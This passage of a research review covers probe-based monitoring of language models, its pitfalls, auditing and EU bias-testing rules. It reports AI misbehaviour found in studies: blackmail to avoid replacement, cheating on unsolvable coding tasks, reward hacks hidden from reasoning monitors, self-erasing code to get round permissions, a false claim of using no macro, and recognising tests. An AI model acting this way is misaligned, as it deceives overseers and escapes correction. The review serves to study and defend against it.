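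These probes were trained on only one set of harmful prompts and one of harmless ones, so other such probes may be better. Still, the results show that a high test score can come from the dataset rather than the concept. Tests of truthfulness have the same problem. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that six surface features of an answer, computed without looking at the question, can help predict whether the answer is labelled true. It proposes removing items until this leakage falls below a chosen level, while keeping the ranking of models roughly the same.

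Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to prevent leakage when building their datasets:

1. They collected 30,000 short passages from old books to use as templates for sentence structure.
2. For each template, a language model wrote one text with the concept and one without it. A line of dialogue from a novel became Jake announcing that he aims to reach a million followers, and Sarah posting that she needs her followers to see something.
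3. A separately prompted classifier relabelled every text. The researchers refined its instructions until it agreed with more than 90% of at least 360 labels assigned by people.
4. They kept only pairs in which one text had the concept and the other did not.

Some leakage remained. A probe still detected ambition with 87% accuracy when it read the average of the model's raw input numbers, before any layer had processed them. Those numbers depend only on which words appear, so word choice alone was enough to predict most of the labels. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't systematically check whether the pairs followed their templates, and that the training and test texts came from the same generator.

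A developer can also look inside the model to see what feeds a probe. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, approximated part of each layer with a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. They could then trace how much each feature contributed to a probe's score, and separately to the model's choice of next word. They removed different groups of features from Gemma-2-2B and measured both effects:

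| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next words changed | Truthfulness score | Next words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those feeding only the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those feeding only the next word | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those feeding both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Much of what the toxicity probe read had no effect on the next word. This makes sense when a neutral report quotes an abusive message, since the model can detect the abuse and still continue neutrally. Truthfulness was more closely tied to the next word. The models were small, and the test covered only the next word, so the features could still affect later text. But tracing which features produce a probe's score lets a developer check more than its accuracy. If most of a harm probe's score comes from features for question marks or multiple-choice layouts, its training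 data need fixing.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

A developer can't collect every kind of input in advance, and a probe may fail on the kinds left out, as Google's early Gemini probes did on very long prompts. Deception is even harder to train for because real examples are scarce. Researchers often train a probe on simple facts that follow an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The facts are identical in both cases, so the probe has to pick up the effect of the instruction.

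Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such probes on ten deception datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard probe, trained only on simple facts, averaged 0.689. The group also made probes with instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, and reported the best one for each dataset:

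| Test set | Standard probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie about known facts (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

MASK tests whether models stay truthful under pressure to lie. A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The wording of the training instructions accounted for 71% of the variation among 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of layer or facts. Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise companies to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. But they chose the matched probes after seeing the results, so the scores in the last column are upper bounds. The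 best single probe they could select in advance averaged 0.721.

Bajwa and Poesio found that performance depended on how closely the new data resembled the training data. The table gives the best of five probes in each case:

| Concept | Familiar data | New data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | Same answers, different instructions | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Role-play in which the answers differ | 0.706 |
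| High stakes | 0.996 | Real conversations | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | Arithmetic instead of general facts | 0.879 |

A probe can score poorly on new data even when the model still represents the concept. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play and tested it on three other datasets, where it scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95 using only 100 directions taken from the role-play data. Those directions contained the necessary information, but the first probe had combined it with features specific to role-play.

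They then looked for directions that would carry over to other datasets. Using labelled examples from a target dataset, they found 8 to 15 directions on which a probe trained only on role-play did nearly as well as one trained on the target. Without such examples, they had a language model describe what each direction seemed to represent and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. Limiting a probe to the 19 most promising directions improved its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on a dataset about concealing insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on one about deliberate underperformance. This way of choosing directions is promising, but it was tested on only one model, which has 8 billion weights.

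Some probes transfer well. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on artificial conversations and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records and conversations about mental health. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. On the set of real conversations where Bajwa and Poesio's probe scored 0.774, the Llama-3.3-70B probe scored about 0.96. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that model size explains the gap. But McKenzie and colleagues' overall score fell only from 0.916 to 0.887 when they used an 8-billion-weight model, so other differences between the studies probably matter too.

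A probe with a high AUROC can still be a weak monitor. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. AUROC covers every threshold, including many that produce far more false alarms than a company could tolerate. The group recommends using probes as a first filter, and found that adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved performance significantly. This is practical for an ordinary monitor but harder for one meant to detect an AI system scheming against its developer, because nobody has a ready supply of labelled examples of such scheming.

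The labels for deception are uncertain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so that an apparent lie is honest in context. They discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model may have evaded the monitor by reflex rather than by planning to deceive. Many of the datasets behind the scores above use role-play or instructions to lie, so a probe's scores on them may not predict whether it would detect strategic deception.

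### Whether to use probes in training

A model trained against a probe may stop representing the concept in a way the probe can detect. The usual advice is therefore to keep probes used for monitoring out of the model's training, so that their readings remain independent evidence.

The opposing view is that some training on internal signals is safe and too useful to give up, because it might prevent bad behaviour that a monitor can only detect. Smith and colleagues list reducing deception during training as one possible use of a detector. The loan model is a reason for caution, although its monitor read text rather than activations.

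How far a probe's reading can be trusted depends largely on how developers use it. Rewarding a model for low readings can train it to produce them without changing its behaviour. This is much less likely under Goodfire's proposal to use probes to find and repair tasks that reward cheating, because the model isn't rewarded for a low reading. But a developer who keeps changing the training until the readings fall is still selecting for low readings. Anyone who uses a probe this way needs other evidence that the behaviour has stopped, such as behavioural tests and a separate probe that played no part in training.

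## Which approach leaves an auditor more to check

A developer can test its own model however it likes, but a regulator, a customer or a rejected applicant can judge it only from what the developer lets them see. What they can see depends heavily on whether the developer chose erasure or monitoring.

### Proof of absence and records of activity

A company that erases gender from a résumé screener is claiming that the model no longer encodes it. An auditor can disprove this with a single probe that recovers gender but, as the leakage tests showed, can't confirm it no matter how many probes fail. It is much easier to check the narrower claim behind LEACE, that women and men have the same average activations. An auditor who has the activations and a gender label for each applicant only needs to compare two averages, allowing for chance differences in the sample.

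A company that monitors its model claims that a probe ran on every conversation and that staff responded to the alarms. Both leave records. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the probe raised 10,089 alarms, and an auditor could read the conversations behind a few hundred of them to see how many alarms were justified.

Misses are much harder to audit. The same probe missed ten harmful conversations among the 989,911 that it didn't flag. An auditor would have to read about 256,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sending the probe harmful requests written by the auditor takes less work. If the auditor sends 300 and the probe catches them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such requests, because a probe with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. This test doesn't expose any real user's conversation, but it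 covers only requests like the auditor's.

The operator also controls the log. It sets the threshold, and it can switch the probe off or hand over only some of the scores. Some scores may be missing without any intent to hide them, because the observing probes that Khatri describes discard unread activations when they fall behind. An auditor could compare the number of scores with the number of requests the operator billed for, but would have to trust the billing records.

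When a developer publishes the weights, erasure is easier to audit than monitoring. Anyone can download the model, train new probes on it and try to restore the missing knowledge, whereas logs from the developer's servers don't record what people do with downloaded copies. When the weights are private, an outsider can't check the activations or the logs without the company's help. If the company allows it, the outsider can still submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name. This test works equally well with erasure or monitoring.

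### Why a fairness audit needs the attribute

A company that wants a gender-blind process may decide not to record gender, but that makes it impossible to check whether the process is fair. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply and the company interviews 400 people. Without knowing the applicants' gender, nobody can tell whether it interviewed 200 from each group or 300 men and 100 women.

Erasure requires the same gender data, both to fit an edit such as LEACE and to recheck the edit when the applicant pool changes, so someone still has to keep a record of applicants' gender after it is erased from the activations.

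A probe could supply missing labels by inferring gender from the original activations. Its mistakes would make discrimination look smaller than it is. If the groups are the same size, the probe is equally accurate for both, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the interview decision, then

measured gap = (2 × probe accuracy − 1) × true gap

With a true gap of 10 percentage points, a probe that is 90% accurate would show a gap of 8 points, and one that is 70% accurate would show only 4. If the probe's mistakes are related to the decision, the measured gap could be too large or too small. For example, the probe might mistake women in engineering for men, and the screener might favour engineers.

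Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, tested whether probes could replace labels in this way. They trained linear probes for attributes such as gender, race, religion and disability on the activations of several language models. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, averaged over the attributes in each dataset:

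| Test data | Probe trained on the same data | Probe trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Online biographies | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Comments labelled for toxicity | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Stereotypical sentences | – | 0.37 |
| Tweets labelled by dialect | – | 0.08 |

The probes were reliable only for gender in the biographies, and only after training on labelled biographies. The score for tweets is low partly because the probes had learned to detect mentions of race rather than a writer's dialect. Schröder and colleagues also tried directions built from short lists of words for each group, which require no labelled texts. These were better at identifying marginalised groups than majority groups, but none of the methods gave convincing results without further work. An auditor would still need some real labels, if only to measure how often the probe is wrong.

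### The EU rule on sensitive data in bias tests

European data protection law restricts the use of labels that some of these audits need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists them, including racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, so the extra protection affects audits of race or disability but not audits of gender alone.

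The EU's AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias. A provider is roughly the developer, and high-risk systems include those that screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the original rule, Article 10(5), with a broader one, Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*.

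Under Article 4a, providers of high-risk systems "may exceptionally process special categories of personal data" to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must also follow the GDPR and meet all six of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and state-of-the-art measures protect security and privacy, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
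- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

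The new article extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers) and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the possible bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a does not require this wider group to look for bias. The European Union justifies the extension by calling the detection and correction of bias a "substantial public interest".

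The six conditions affect erasure and monitoring differently. Karvonen and Marks found their race direction using short scenarios that another AI model had written, so a developer could build an edit that removes it without using real people's data. Fitting LEACE to real applicants would require race labels, but only while the developer fits and checks the eraser. Monitoring with a probe would mean estimating every applicant's race for as long as the screener was in use, which would be much harder to defend as strictly necessary.

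The conditions also make outside audits harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties stops a company from giving an auditor its applicants' race labels. The auditor could write the test for the company's staff to run, but would have to trust them to run it properly. Once the company deletes the data, a later auditor can't repeat the test on the same people. Testing the screener with pairs of applications under invented names avoids both problems, but it can't show how the screener treats real applicants.

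Some of these restrictions are deliberate. The EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that the permission stay limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The amendments also postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 4a already applies, so that providers can test for bias before those obligations begin.

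### The privacy objection to probes

A probe that infers race or health is a form of surveillance. An applicant may leave a disability off her résumé because she doesn't want the employer to know about it. If a probe infers that she is probably disabled and the monitor stores its score, the company has a record of something she chose not to disclose. Someone could steal that record or use it against her, even if the company created it to protect her.

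Many such records would also be wrong when the illness is uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 applicants have an illness, a probe that correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others would create 40 correct health records and 95 false ones.

A probe's labelled scores are easy to search and keep, whereas the model's activations are normally temporary and unreadable to the company's staff. Supporters of monitoring would therefore do better to propose limits on what the company stores than to argue that the information is already in the activations. The company could run the probe on one sample of applicants, calculate the average interview rate for each group, and delete the individual scores. It could then measure a gap between groups, but not investigate an individual complaint.

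The objection is weaker for safety monitoring, because a reading for reward hacking describes the model rather than a person. It partly applies to misuse probes, because their scores describe what users ask for. When Anthropic groups its self-assessment flags by customer, it creates a record of each customer's suspected misuse, and that record can also be wrong.

### Emotion directions and the fear of concealment

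Another risk of suppression is that a model can learn to hide what its developer wants to see. This can happen only in training, if the developer rewards the model for showing less of an unwanted state or keeps training it with an edit in place, which may reward it for finding a way around the edit. Subtracting a direction from a finished model's activations doesn't reward the model for anything, so it can't teach the model to hide.

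Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) makes this argument about emotions. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each one. They ran the stories back through the model and found a direction in its activations for each emotion. The directions responded to more than emotional words. When the researchers raised the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user claimed to have taken to increasingly dangerous levels, and changed nothing else in the prompt, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. Anthropic points out that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

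The researchers then tested whether these directions affect behaviour. In one fictional scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, while the released version rarely does. Adding the "desperate" direction to the early version's activations raised that rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage.

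Coding tasks that no honest solution could satisfy gave a similar result. The "desperate" reading rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once its cheating solution passed the tests. Adding "desperate" increased cheating, and adding "calm" reduced it.

Subtracting "calm" produced cheating with obvious signs of agitation, including outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning looked composed and methodical, so someone who read only the text would have had no warning.

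The researchers therefore suggest monitoring these directions during training and use, so that a rise in desperation could trigger a closer look at the model's output. They argue this might work better than checking for a list of specific bad behaviours, since desperation can arise in many situations. They also warn that training a model not to express emotions may leave the representations in place and teach it to mask them, a kind of deception that could spread to other behaviour.

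The experiments support part of this argument. They show that a representation can influence behaviour without any sign of it in the text, so a developer could train a model to stop showing the signs without removing the influence. But the researchers changed the activations of a finished model. They did not train a model to suppress emotional language and check whether it became more deceptive, so the warning about masking is still a prediction.

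A monitor for desperation would also raise many false alarms. The directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the text at that moment, whoever is feeling it. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" reading first rose as the model processed the executive's emails begging a colleague to keep the affair secret. A customer service model that processes desperate messages all day could set off such a monitor constantly.

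### Emotions or situations

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) questions whether the directions represent emotions. A model may instead represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching. People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction built from stories about desperate characters will also pick up how few options those characters have. The monitor's reading would then be a proxy for whatever drives the behaviour, and the monitor would miss dangerous situations that people don't describe in emotional terms.

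Peiris's evidence comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report Anthropic published with that model. In one case, the model's desperation reading rose before it cheated. In another, positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while negative ones made the model stop and think. In a third, the model was trying to prove something that can't be proved. Its "desperate" reading rose during honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

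Peiris thinks a sequence of situations explains all of this more simply: first there is no way forward, then there seems to be one, and then the work is finished. But this explanation is also very flexible, because one can find a situation to fit almost any result after the fact. Peiris also argues that if desperation drove the cheating, the text should have looked desperate, but an internal state can affect a decision without affecting the tone of the writing.

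The critique leads to a test that could settle the matter. The system card describes two episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing. In one, it got around a restriction on its permissions using code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a margin of error so that its answer would look less suspicious. Anthropic's published analysis of these episodes used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into thousands of separate patterns called features. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, but the analysis didn't include the emotion readings.

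Peiris proposes taking those readings. If they stayed flat while the concealment features were active, an emotion monitor would have missed some of the most worrying behaviour in the report. If the readings and the features moved together, that would strengthen the case for emotion monitoring. Until someone publishes the result, a company that monitors emotions should also monitor concealment directly.

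### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

Better evidence that suppression can lead to concealment comes from a training run at Google. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a small run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

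| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted only the words would have concluded that the penalty was working. To see what probably happened, imagine 100 reward hacks at the start, 11 unmentioned and 89 open. If the total grew by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 unmentioned and 80 open. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth. This estimate is rough because the 26% refers to features of the solutions, not a count of hacks.

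In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the written reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The accident shows the danger of training against the signal that developers use for monitoring. Because the result concerns text rather than activations, it doesn't show that erasing a direction teaches concealment or that a model can hide from a probe. A probe might have detected the silent hacks, since nothing in this run rewarded the model for changing its activations in ways a probe would miss.

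Written reasoning may also become less useful without any such accident. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control its content when they do write it. Better text prediction and some changes in model design made models better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. The study concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Auditors will therefore depend more on activations, which outsiders usually can't see.

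### When a model recognises a test

Even an auditor with full access to a model's behaviour has a problem if the model behaves differently when tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a blackmail scenario as artificial might refuse to blackmail anyone in the test but do it in a real company. Developers usually notice evaluation awareness when a model mentions it, but a model can represent a situation as a test without writing anything about it.

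Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that turns activations into readable text. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The method trains two further models, both of which start as copies of the one under study:

1. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token and writes a short description of them.
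2. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make fewer errors.

The researchers measure success as

share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't need anyone to choose a concept in advance, so it can reveal things an auditor hadn't thought to look for.

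In one version of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test. But the description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, the researchers generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

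By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, its written text never mentioned being tested. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of them about designing evaluations.

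These percentages are useful for comparisons but not as estimates of how often the model recognises a test. A response counts if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so errors add up. If each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly mentioning a test, independently of the others, 4.9% of responses would be flagged by mistake. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail evaluation, it found less awareness than the model openly stated, because the 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned the test.

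Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of this awareness fell, as it should, when prompts became more realistic. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone working in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some of the differences could be due to chance.

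They also suppressed the representation itself. To get a direction, they took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matching prompt that didn't say so. Adding this direction increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness. In the audit of Opus 4.6, they had subtracted the direction on nine alignment evaluations. Six showed almost no awareness to begin with, but on the other three, measured awareness and the model's open mentions of testing both fell steadily as they subtracted more.

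Part of the fall in measured awareness is automatic, because the edit changes the same activations that the verbaliser reads. The fall in open mentions is better evidence, and so are the results from rewriting the prompts without editing activations. These experiments measured awareness, not misbehaviour, so they don't show whether Opus 4.6 behaved well because it recognised the tests.

To check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test, an auditor could suppress the direction for that recognition and count how often the model misbehaves, as in the kind of erasure trial described earlier for reward hacking. If misbehaviour rises more than it does when the auditor suppresses a random direction, the good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

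### How far an auditor can rely on the descriptions

The same method has exposed other behaviour that the models' text concealed. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of automated script, after being told not to. It then added a line to its code saying it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the task's grader, and Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* summarises the case as the model thinking about how to avoid detection.

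In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Long before the answer began, the descriptions referred to a user whose first language was Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The second case is stronger evidence because the researchers could confirm it without the descriptions, which often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable, and a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text, but they couldn't check claims about what the model intended in the same way, so an auditor should treat a description as a lead and look for other evidence.

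The researchers also tested whether such leads help in a full investigation. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents that could read the descriptions sometimes identified the cause without seeing any of the model's training data, which is promising for outside auditors, who rarely see that data. But the descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of individual flaws the agents found. Agents using sparse autoencoder features did not reliably do better than agents without them.

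The method requires too much compute for continuous monitoring. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens. An auditor can therefore use it only on selected passages, but can run a linear probe on the whole transcript.

Dubach also warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would encourage it to satisfy the reader and so weaken the audit. A developer could do this without telling anyone, so an outside auditor would need to know how the developer trained the model as well as what its activations seem to contain.

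Access also limits what an outside auditor can check. Anthropic has released the training code and finished systems for several open models, so anyone can use the method on those. Using it on Claude requires activations that only Anthropic can provide.
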